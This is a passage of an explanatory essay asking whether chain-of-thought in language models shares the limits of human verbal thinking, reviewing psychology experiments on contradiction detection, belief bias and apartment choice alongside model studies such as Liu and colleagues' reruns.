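# Does Verbal Reasoning in Language Models Have the Same Limits as in People?

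## Thinking in words: what is being compared in people and in models

Language models usually get more mathematics problems right when they write out their working before answering. In a well-known experiment, people who wrote a detailed description of a face they had just seen did worse at picking it out of a set of similar faces. Both tasks involved putting information into words before answering, which usually helps the models but made the people in the experiment less accurate.

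A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems run on such models. Some models, called multimodal, take images as well as text. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer, is its chain-of-thought. The human counterpart is verbal thinking, a broad term for putting thoughts into words during a task. If the two share the same limits, decades of psychology experiments offer hints about which tasks a model should answer straight away, without a chain-of-thought. The comparison also helps determine how far a chain-of-thought can be read the way psychologists read the transcript of a person thinking aloud, as a trace of how the answer came about.

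### How a chain-of-thought works

A model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To choose each token, it runs a fixed amount of computation over its context window, the text and images it can consult at that moment. It then adds the new token to the text and runs again. If the model has to answer 24 × 36 at once, it must compute the digits of 864 from the question alone. If it first writes that 24 × 6 is 144 and 24 × 30 is 720, both results become part of the input for the tokens that follow, and it only has to add them.

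Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, put this procedure into a formula. Let x be the text so far, f(x) the next token the model picks, and the dot the joining of one piece of text to another. Then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

A language model adds one token at a time, choosing each by reading all the text before it, so each written token can carry an intermediate result forward. Without these written tokens, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has little ability to work through steps in sequence. Earlier proofs showed that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve certain step-by-step problems for inputs of every length, even with ideal settings. One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

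How far writing removes this limit depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A slightly idealised transformer can follow any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols, if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length. It can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time if the number of steps grows as some power of the length. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute if its settings were right. They give a good reason to expect writing to help on problems whose steps depend on one another, but they do not guarantee that a trained model will write the useful steps, and they give no particular reason to expect writing to help on tasks without such steps.

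The technique came before this theory. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM 540B model eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, and it then reached the highest accuracy recorded until then on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. Researchers soon found that simply asking a model to think step by step could also work. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write a long chain-of-thought by default.

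The gains from chain-of-thought vary widely by task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with an immediate answer, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (those that a computer program could solve, e.g., sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, performance averaged 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without. The team's own tests of 14 models showed a similar pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Chain-of-thought helped models mainly in carrying out calculations and less in planning them, which fits the account that written steps store intermediate results.

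Each of these gains is measured against direct answering, in which a model must give its answer at once, with no reasoning text. (Papers often call this "zero-shot", although strictly that term means only that the prompt contains no worked examples.) Direct answering is hard to enforce. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 freely downloadable models for only the final answer, without working. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of those contained a step of reasoning. When a stricter prompt forbade working under any circumstances, a third of the replies were still long.

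As a remedy, Ariel and colleagues tried writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it 16 tokens later. This greatly changed the measured benefit of chain-of-thought. For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, chain-of-thought raised the competition mathematics score by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, and by 16.0 points over the forced answers. A study that asks for direct answers without limiting their length may be comparing chain-of-thought with answers that contain only somewhat less reasoning.

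### What people do when they put thoughts into words

Thinking aloud means speaking one's thoughts as they come, without being asked to explain or describe them. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Describing requires a person to find words for what they see or do, including details they might otherwise never have noticed. Explaining also requires giving reasons, usually to a listener who must be able to follow them. Deliberating means weighing a question at some length before deciding, which a person can do silently.

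Psychologists long distrusted all such reports as forms of introspection, a method that had been discredited. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this treated several procedures as one, even though their effects differed. Their 1980 paper, *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished three levels. At Level 1, a person says what is already in verbal form in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. At Level 2, the person must first translate a thought into words from another form, such as an image. At Level 3, the instructions create extra work. The person must search their thoughts for a particular kind, as drivers do when an experimenter asks them to report every traffic hazard, or must come up with motives and reasons that the task itself did not require. The theory's central claim is that putting thoughts into words changes thinking only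 if the instructions demand information that the person would not otherwise have paid attention to.

On this view, thinking aloud should not affect accuracy, but being asked for explanations should change how people think. In their 1998 paper, Ericsson and Simon argued that people who explain themselves have to spell out their ideas for a listener, and so drift towards more orderly methods that are easier to communicate. They wrote that such instructions often change performance, usually for the better. They pointed to students who understood and recalled material better after an experimenter prompted them to explain it to themselves.

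The largest test of these claims is Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, where "reactive" means that reporting changes performance. They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task without such reports. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = −.03, which they could not distinguish from zero and which corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation in performance. The result held when they allowed for whether a task was mainly visual. Describing and explaining, however, improved performance on average compared with silence. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

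Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but later evidence largely agrees. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports two studies, with 201 participants in total, in which thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on word problems that tempt people towards a wrong answer. But thinking aloud sometimes improves performance. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe an experiment in which older adults gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, when they thought aloud. Younger adults showed no such gain, and neither did the older adults on mental multiplication or two other tasks. Nobody has yet given a good explanation for this.

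Timing partly explains why describing a face can do harm even though describing helps on average. The meta-analysis covered people who spoke while they worked, whereas people in the face experiment wrote their descriptions after the face had gone and before the recognition test. *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity* (Ericsson, 2002) attributes the harm to the instructions, which required participants to describe every feature in detail and keep going for five minutes. This explanation is plausible and preserves the theory, but it also means that the well-known cases of harm from verbal thinking are weak evidence about thinking aloud as such.

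A chain of thought does not fit neatly into this scheme. It tends to come in whole sentences and in an order a reader can follow, so by Ericsson and Simon's criteria it looks more like explaining than thinking aloud. Yet it also does work that a person multiplying 24 by 36 does silently. The person still has partial products such as 24 × 6 = 144 in working memory if they stop talking, but a model that writes nothing has no 144 on the page for later steps to use.

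The baselines differ for the same reason. A silent participant goes on thinking, perhaps partly in words, for as long as the experimenter allows, but a model that answers directly gets no comparable interval. Psychologists who compare a talking group with a silent one therefore test how speech or writing affects thinking that would have happened anyway, while researchers who compare chain-of-thought with direct answering also vary how much computation precedes the answer. Extra computation should help, if it has any effect, so the cases where a model does worse with a chain-of-thought are the more surprising ones.

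### Six psychology experiments, rerun on models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for kinds of tasks on which chain-of-thought lowers a model's performance. People use models for too many things to test them all, so the team guessed that tasks on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse would be a good place to start. They published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

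Liu and colleagues began from psychology papers that report harm from verbal thinking, sorted the tasks into six types, and chose the study they considered most representative of each. They deliberately selected exceptions, and they note that verbal thinking very often has positive effects. For example, people who deliberate longer do better on questions with a tempting wrong answer. They also note that for one of the six types, learning artificial grammars, only some studies find that looking for verbal rules does harm.

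Liu and colleagues did not expect all six effects to carry over to models. Three of the human effects seem to stem from language itself, or from the habit of generalising that goes with it. Words are poor at capturing the fine detail of a face or the statistical patterns in letter strings, and explaining draws people towards broad rules even when the data contain exceptions. Models learn from language and write in it, so they might well share these weaknesses. The other three effects seem to depend on something particular to people, such as a lack of training in logic, a bodily sense of how objects move, or a small working memory. Liu and colleagues thought chain-of-thought was less likely to harm performance in these cases. They published their predictions together with the results, so the predictions carry less weight than if they had been made public beforehand.

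| Task | What people did in the condition with worse results | Prediction for models | Result with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a contradiction | Explained how two conflicting statements could both be true, then judged them | Harm less likely | Mixed: large gains in some models, losses in others |
| Choosing an apartment | Deliberated over the options | Harm less likely | Mostly gains |
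| Judging water in a tilted glass | Thought verbally, without imagining the movement | Harm less likely | No clear difference |
| Learning an artificial grammar | Put into words what they had learned about letter strings | Harm | Losses in most models |
| Recognising a face | Wrote a description of the face | Harm | Lower scores in every model |
| Learning categories with exceptions | Explained why items belonged to their category | Harm | Slower learning in every model |

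The predictions did well at this level of detail. The idea has also begun to appear in other work. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, warns that verbal reasoning may be counterproductive on tasks that rely on implicit cognition, and cites the Liu study among its evidence.

The model experiments used much the same design throughout. For direct answering, the model was asked for an answer and its reply was cut off after 10 tokens. For chain-of-thought, it was asked to reason first or to think step by step, usually with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The apartment task needed 8,000 because the reasoning did not finish in 1,000. The 10-token cap leaves almost no room for the unrequested reasoning that Ariel and colleagues found. A model that began to explain itself would run out of space before it answered, but that would tend to lower the scores for direct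 answering and make chain-of-thought look better than it was, so the cap is an unlikely source of the losses with chain-of-thought.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, several of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models, and two open multimodal models from the InternVL2 series. No task used all of them. The artificial grammar task used nine models, and the task involving categories with exceptions used only three, partly because weaker models could not sustain a long conversation. The team could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared its answers with direct answers from GPT-4o, a different model.

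All of these models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. On an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o1-preview about 136, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. The scores in the Liu study are therefore not estimates of what a current model would achieve. There is some sign, however, that reasoning can still lower a score. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on manipulating individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning mode off when the prompt contained a single worked example. For Gemma4-31B, the mode made practically no difference on four of the tasks, where scores were already near the maximum. Repeating the full Liu design on the strongest systems would be difficult because, as Ariel and colleagues report, the flagship models of three leading developers can no longer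 be run with reasoning switched off.

The comparison is also difficult because "harmed by verbal thinking" meant something different in each of the original human experiments. In the face experiment, one group wrote descriptions while the comparison group spent the same five minutes on an unrelated task. In the apartment experiment, people who deliberated, without having to speak or write, chose worse than people whom the experimenter had distracted. In the contradiction experiment, everyone gave an explanation, either before or after the judgement. None of these is thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. The models, by contrast, received nearly the same general request to reason in every task. Only for the contradictions did the main tests also include a prompt close to the human instruction, which told the model to explain why the second statement could be true before it answered.

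## Spotting a contradiction after trying to explain it

The psychologists Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird study what people do when two statements conflict. One of their problems starts with the generalisation that if someone pulled the trigger, then the gun fired. It then adds that someone pulled the trigger, but the gun did not fire. The first statement, "if A then B", rules out only the case in which A is true and B is false. The second statement, "A, but not B", describes that case, so the two cannot both be true. If the second statement were only that the gun did not fire, there would be no conflict, because both statements would be true if nobody pulled the trigger.

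When an experimenter asks why the gun did not fire, most people who face the conflicting pair offer a cause, such as that someone had unloaded it. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, report that people even rate the whole explanation (someone unloaded the gun, and so there were no bullets in it) as more probable than either half alone. This is an error, because two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. Many people also prefer a causal explanation for the pair that does not conflict, although "no one pulled the trigger" would be enough to explain why the gun did not fire.

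### How explaining hides the conflict

*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports, from five studies, that people who had first made up an explanation for a contradiction were then worse at recognising that the statements contradicted each other. The second study ruled out the possibility that participants were only giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. In the fifth, every participant completed all the conditions, so the result did not depend on comparing different groups. The control conditions in all five studies showed that participants could detect comparable contradictions.

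Two of the experiments included a control that is important for the comparison with models. Instead of explaining the contradiction, some participants judged which of the events was more surprising, or justified such a judgement. They showed no loss. Justifying a judgement means putting reasons into words, which Ericsson and Simon would place at Level 3, the kind of report they expected to change thinking. Since it did no harm here, the damage must come from thinking up a story in which both statements hold. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect harm from reasoning in words as such.

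Khemlani and Johnson-Laird propose that explaining changes how people read the generalisation. Once people have thought of an unloaded gun, they start to read "if someone pulled the trigger, then the gun fired" as meaning that guns fire when people pull the trigger unless something prevents it. The generalisation now holds only by default, so a gun that failed to fire is compatible with it. On this account, explainers may reason correctly from the statement as they now understand it, but they have mistakenly replaced the original statement with a weaker one.

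Related experiments support the idea that knowledge of causes drives the change. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, describe an earlier study in which people read that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that someone was bitten and survived. People more often proposed an antidote or heavy clothing than simply said that a viper's bite is not always deadly, and they also chose such explanations over the simpler repairs when they could compare them. In the 2015 paper's first experiment, 32 people read short sequences such as a man putting a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsing and a vase breaking. When they then learned that the first event had not happened, they still believed in the later events only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for sequences of unrelated events. The shelf could have collapsed for some other reason, but participants had linked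 the events into a causal chain and gave up the later events along with the first.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's research group argues in *Explanatory reasoning* that the habit of explaining contradictions helps people interpret generalisations sensibly and follow what others say. Most everyday generalisations are meant to allow exceptions, and a listener who called each exception a contradiction would be tiresome. But the habit does harm when the question is whether the statements, taken strictly, can both be true.

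### The same task with 3,216 questions

The human study used 12 hand-written pairs of claims. Liu and colleagues kept the form of the task but used 1,608 pairs. Of these, 833 came from MNLI and 675 from SNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs in which human annotators marked whether the second sentence follows from the first. GPT-4o wrote the other 100. The team kept only pairs in which A entails B, and limited each claim to seven words.

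One such pair might be "a man is playing a guitar" and "a man is playing an instrument". The first statement would then be "If a man is playing a guitar, then it is always the case that a man is playing an instrument." Each pair yielded two questions. In one, the second statement had the form "A, but it is not the case that B", which contradicts the first statement. In the other, it was just "It is not the case that B", which does not contradict it. Half of the 3,216 questions had the answer "yes", so guessing would score 50%.

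The model had to say whether both statements, "as explicitly stated", could be true at the same time. When answering directly, it could reply only "yes" or "no". There were also two chain-of-thought prompts. One asked the model to reason before answering, and the other, which was closer to the human experiment, asked it to explain why the second statement could be true. The two prompts gave very similar scores, and Liu and colleagues report their average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with direct answering before the arrow, chain-of-thought after it, and the change in percentage points in brackets.

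| Model | MNLI pairs | SNLI pairs | Pairs written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2 → 93.9 (+40.7) | 51.4 → 94.3 (+42.9) | 51.0 → 74.0 (+23.0) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 → 81.6 (+26.0) | 50.4 → 82.3 (+31.9) | 50.0 → 65.8 (+15.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 → 67.5 (+2.3) | 67.4 → 69.8 (+2.4) | 56.7 → 57.8 (+1.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7 → 58.8 (−3.9) | 66.2 → 58.7 (−7.5) | 54.5 → 51.8 (−2.7) |
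| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2 → 68.2 (−5.0) | 68.8 → 63.9 (−4.9) | 60.5 → 61.5 (+1.0) |

The reasoning model o1-preview scored 86.5%, but it was tested on only 30 of the questions built from GPT-4o's pairs, so its score is uncertain by roughly 12 points in either direction.

GPT-4o and Llama gained a lot on MNLI and SNLI. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini lost between about 4 and 8 points on these sets, and with more than 1,300 questions in each, chance would seldom produce losses that large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains of about 2 points could easily be noise, as could every change of 3 points or less on the much smaller third set. Liu and colleagues say that the two models that lost ground did best with direct answers, and suggest that their losses may mirror the human effect. This description fits Gemini but not Claude 3 Opus, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3 Opus with direct answers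 on all three sets and lost nothing by writing first.

### Is knowledge of logic the reason?

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to what models have learned. The human participants had no expertise in logic, whereas a model's training text contains many logic puzzles and textbooks, and a chain-of-thought lets the model apply what it learned from them. GPT-4o's jump from near chance to 94% seems to be an example. Introductory logic texts teach that "if A then B" excludes "A and not B", so a model that writes the two statements in symbols needs little further reasoning to spot the contradiction.

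The explanation does not easily account for the differences between models. All five models in the table trained on vast amounts of text, and it would be strange if Llama 3.1 had absorbed the elementary logic of conditionals and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not. If knowledge of logic were the main factor, chain-of-thought should have helped all of them to some degree. The human results also pose a problem, because the participants in *Hidden conflicts* could detect comparable contradictions in the control conditions, so they did not need formal training for the task itself. Training might still protect people from being misled by their own explanations, but testing that would require running the experiment with logicians.

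The scores for direct answering suggest another reading. GPT-4o and Llama scored at or close to 50% without a chain-of-thought, so any harm from reasoning could hardly have shown up in their scores. Their gains show that writing helps a model do something it could not do in one step, as the theory of chain-of-thought would predict. The human effect concerns people who can do the task and get worse at it. The nearest counterparts are the three models that scored clearly above chance on MNLI and SNLI with direct answers. None of them clearly gained from reasoning, and two got worse. On this reading, the result is much closer to the human one than the large average gain suggests, although a model that scores 65% is hardly competent at the task.

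The overall scores also combine two opposite mistakes. A model can miss a contradiction, as explaining made people do, or see one where there is none, for example by treating "not B" as if it clashed with "if A then always B". A model that called every pair contradictory would catch every contradiction and still score 50%. If GPT-4o's direct answers were like that, its 40-point gain came entirely from recognising consistent pairs and does not measure its ability to spot contradictions. If it had instead called every pair consistent, the gain came entirely from spotting contradictions, which explaining made people worse at. Liu and colleagues published overall accuracy, which cannot separate these cases. The losses of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini likewise match the human effect only if they consist of missed contradictions.

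The wording of the questions also made the human mistake less likely. The phrase "as explicitly stated" directs attention to the literal sentence and away from the default reading. The explanation prompt was also a weaker version of the task that misled people. It required only an explanation of why the second statement could be true, which a model can give without considering the first. For example, a model can write "The gun may have been unloaded" to explain why someone could pull the trigger without the gun firing, and then still point out that the generalisation allows no such case. A prompt to explain how both statements could be true together would have required the model to reconcile them. The two reasoning prompts may have given such similar scores because explaining does not mislead models as it does people, or because the second prompt never produced the kind of explanation that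 misleads people.

The choice of sentences probably matters as well. The statements about triggers and viper bites have familiar exceptions, so a person can easily find a cause that reconciles them. It is much harder to think of an everyday story in which a man plays a guitar without playing an instrument. Many of the MNLI and SNLI pairs will be like the guitar example, since the team chose pairs in which A entails B. The 100 pairs from GPT-4o may be closer to the human material, because GPT-4o was asked for true statements of the form "if A then B", which would naturally bring up everyday causes and effects. Chain-of-thought helped much less on these pairs, with GPT-4o reaching only 74%, against 94% on the other two sets, from a nearly identical starting point. We would expect this if explanations led the model to explain away some of the contradictions, though the generated sentences may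 simply have been harder or less clear.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) later tested the ability to notice contradictions separately. Models received a set of statements about the relative positions of places on an invented map that could not all be true. They had to either infer how two of the places were related or point out the inconsistency. Over 380 such cases, GPT-4o pointed it out 15% of the time, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini did so 91% and 99% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, 58%. Because every case contained a contradiction, the test doesn't measure how often these models would report a contradiction where there was none. The results do show that long reasoning often goes together with noticing contradictions, at least where the material is abstract and doesn't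 invite a causal explanation.

### Believable conclusions

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's participants made mistakes because they let their knowledge of the world override the statements they were given. The same thing happens in belief bias, a much-studied tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since many things that need water are not flowers. People often accept such arguments, and often reject valid ones whose conclusions are absurd.

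Thinking longer seems to help people judge whether a conclusion follows. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, cite experiments in which a time limit made people rely more on how believable a conclusion was and less on whether it followed. If models are similar, chain-of-thought should reduce their belief bias, and it mostly does.

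Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on a set of 1,280 arguments with two premises and a conclusion, covering all 64 logical types. They measured bias by comparing a model's accuracy when believability pointed to the right answer with its accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one:

bias = ½ [(valid and believable − valid and unbelievable) + (invalid and unbelievable − invalid and believable)],

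where each term is the accuracy on arguments of that kind. A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that it decides every verdict. With direct answering, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 100% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but on only 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments the figures were 98.0% when the conclusion was unbelievable and 67.5% when it was believable. The bias is half of 39.1 plus 30.5 points, or 0.348. Chain-of-thought brought it down to 0.096, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Most of what remained in Qwen2.5-32B was a readiness to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, where its accuracy was still 13 points lower than for unbelievable ones.

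Bertolazzi and colleagues also took the average pattern of a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid. They did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could switch its verdict on an argument from invalid to valid, so the overlap affects the answers. The overlap was present both with and without chain-of-thought, so writing out steps seems to help a model answer correctly without removing its confusion between validity and truth.

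How much chain-of-thought helps depends on the model. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored smaller open models by multiplying overall accuracy by one minus the belief bias, so an accurate but biased model scores lower. On English arguments, chain-of-thought raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 50.8 to 81.7 out of 100, and Gemma-2-9B from 51.8 to 69.9. Mistral-7B rose only from 30.2 to 34.3. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, Qwen's gain disappeared. Maraia and colleagues argue that the written steps often contain the same intuitions that bias the answer. For example, a model biased towards accepting "roses are flowers" may write steps that support it.

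They then trained small add-on networks to adjust a model's internal activity. When the model read an argument about flowers and water, the networks shifted its activity towards what the same argument about X and Y would produce. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's English score to 95.4. The networks learned from arguments already labelled valid or invalid, so some of the improvement may come from that extra training. Still, the result fits the idea that these models can often handle an argument's logical form but familiar content gets in the way. Liu and colleagues' explanation would then need a qualification, because knowing logic helps a model only to the extent that it uses that knowledge when reasoning.

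Stronger models show little belief bias to begin with. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) found belief bias in 12 of 14 models, with an average of 10.8 points and a range from under 2 points in the best models to 46.9 in the worst. The average needs some caution because the study counted conclusions about made-up things, such as "blargs" and "zimons", as unbelievable, so a model that says "invalid" too often would look biased. The study also shows little about the effect of writing out the reasoning, since its chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to think step by step but reply with exactly one word.

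### Can models explain a contradiction away?

In belief bias, the conclusion is attractive from the start, whereas the explainers in *Hidden conflicts* had to invent an explanation. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested whether models can do this. One of their examples is a woman who hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if she fetches it for her colleagues. The researchers gave 13 models 195 pairs of sentences that a separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, had labelled contradictory. An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the first sentence and if the judge decided that the second sentence followed from the first sentence and the explanation together.

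All 13 models succeeded more often when they reasoned first. The improvement was large for some (gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, went from 35% to 62%) and negligible for others (gpt-5.6-sol stayed at about 62%). When the models did reason first, however, longer outputs tended to have worse explanations. Doubling the length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after Chan and colleagues controlled for the model and the number of human annotators who had called the pair contradictory. This is a correlation, and part of it may reflect pairs that were difficult in ways the annotators' votes did not capture.

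So a model can produce the kind of story that misled Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's participants, and the story can reverse another model's judgment that two sentences conflict. The reversal is usually reasonable here, because the sentences were only loosely contradictory (on average, 38% of annotators had not called them contradictions) and the explanation added information that made them compatible. The judge model also rejected almost all the explanations that Chan and colleagues had written to sound relevant without resolving the contradiction. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues had a model explain how two strictly incompatible statements about triggers or vipers could both be true and then counted how many of the contradictions it missed.

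## Choosing the best apartment from a long list of features

The two statements in a contradiction problem fit easily into working memory, but a choice between apartments can involve dozens of facts, too many to keep in mind at once. Dijksterhuis (2004), in *Think Different*, argued that careful thought is a poor way to make such a choice because conscious attention can handle only about seven items at a time, so people who deliberate settle on a few features and neglect the rest. He proposed that unconscious processes have a far larger capacity and keep combining the information while a person attends to something else. If so, people should choose better after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of deliberation.

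### Forty-eight statements about four apartments

In his first experiment, 63 students read 48 statements about four apartments in Amsterdam, 12 for each. The statements appeared one at a time, in random order. One apartment had eight good features and four bad ones, another had four good and eight bad, and the other two had six of each. Some students rated the apartments immediately. Others first had three minutes to think carefully about them. The rest spent the three minutes watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a digit matched the one two places back, a task demanding enough to keep them from thinking about the apartments.

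Each statement stayed on the screen for four seconds. Liu and colleagues give this figure in their main text but mistakenly give one second in their appendix. They also say the students chose an apartment, but in this experiment the students rated each one from 1 to 10.

Dijksterhuis measured success by subtracting each student's rating of the worst apartment from their rating of the best. The average difference was 1.23 points after distraction, 0.44 after deliberation and 0.47 for students who answered at once. The advantage of distraction over deliberation was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p < .08).

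In the second experiment, students did choose an apartment, using lists of 15 statements about each one. Sixteen of the 27 distracted students (59%) chose the best apartment, as did 16 of the 34 who deliberated (47%) and 12 of the 33 who chose at once (36%). Dijksterhuis reported no test of the difference between 59% and 47%. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, point out that it cannot have been significant, because even the larger gap between 59% and 36% missed the conventional threshold. Dijksterhuis had counted that larger gap as significant by using a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. Of the three experiments, only the third, in which 145 students rated three possible roommates, showed a significant advantage for distraction over deliberation.

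The students who deliberated did not do significantly worse than those who answered at once in any of these experiments, and in the second and third they did slightly better. Dijksterhuis had not predicted that they would do worse, since he thought that people who deliberate also benefit from some unconscious thought in the meantime. The harm he described appears only when deliberation is compared with distraction. A model that answers directly has no period of distraction, so its nearest human counterpart is the student who answers at once. On that comparison, the original experiments give no reason to expect a chain-of-thought to do harm.

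### Does distraction help people choose?

Many psychologists tried to reproduce the result. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn counted 55 published experiments comparing distraction with deliberation. People who were distracted did better in 25, people who deliberated did better in 4, and 26 found no significant difference. In all but one of the experiments that favoured distraction, the people who deliberated did no better than chance, so distraction rarely had an advantage when the deliberating group could do the task.

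Supporters of the theory attributed the mixed record to differences in method, arguing that experiments that found no advantage for distraction had used the wrong set-up. A 2011 meta-analysis by Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues combined published and unpublished data and found an average advantage of 0.218 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.130 to 0.307). The advantage was larger, for example, when the statements were grouped by apartment, when they appeared quickly, when pictures accompanied them, and when the distracting task was a word-search puzzle.

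Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested this with 399 students in an experiment that met all of those conditions. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, deliberating before one choice and solving a word-search puzzle before the other. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .30). For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

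They also tested the first choices against the results of six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters, in which 62% of distracted participants had chosen correctly, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. The new data were 7.83 times more probable if distraction had no effect than if it had an effect of the kind those experiments suggested. This is good evidence against a large advantage from distraction, but much weaker evidence against an advantage of two or three percentage points, which would hardly support advice to stop thinking about difficult decisions.

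The same paper includes a meta-analysis of 61 results. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies, whose results vary most by chance. The more precise studies found either no difference or an advantage for deliberation. This pattern suggests that small studies with the opposite result went unpublished. When Nieuwenstein and colleagues used a standard statistical procedure to fill in ten such results, the average fell to 0.018, close to zero. The corrected figure is an estimate, because the procedure relies on the assumption that, if no results were missing, those of equally precise studies would spread evenly around the average.

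Dijksterhuis disputed this, telling Scientific American in *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All* that the meta-analysis would have reached a different conclusion if it had included every earlier experiment. According to the magazine, however, only one of the excluded experiments on choices of this kind had claimed an advantage for distraction. A later review defending the theory, *A Case for Thinking Without Consciousness*, concludes that there is "quite some evidence" for unconscious thought, particularly on complex problems that matter to the thinker. Still, interest among researchers seems to have fallen. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows publications on the theory slowly decreasing since 2011, although citations kept rising.

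The best later evidence for distraction comes from Garrison and Handley (2017), in *Not Merely Experiential*. They gave 319 students descriptions of three possible roommates and interrupted the descriptions with short periods of either deliberation or anagrams. On a 10-point scale, the students who solved anagrams rated the best roommate 2.61 points above the worst, compared with 1.85 points for those who deliberated (p = .011). They were not significantly more likely to choose the best roommate (70.1% against 62.6%). So distraction may help people form clearer impressions, at least when the information is presented this way. But Liu and colleagues wanted to compare models with people on choices, and the largest experiments find no reliable effect of distraction on those.

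Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that participants form a preference while the statements are appearing, before the three minutes begin, and then stick to it. In their account, the distracted participants remember their preference, and the others look for reasons to support it. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer did not choose any better.

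### The same choice with 320 statements

To make the task hard for a model, Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 12 to 80. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote one positive statement, one negative and two more neutral ones. It then scored every statement from −5 to 5 by how much it would affect the apartment's desirability to an average tenant. Each apartment consisted of one randomly chosen statement per feature, and each question offered four apartments, so the model had 320 statements in its context window throughout.

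The best apartment was the one with the highest total score. If sᵢ is the score of the statement about feature i, then

total = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈₀.

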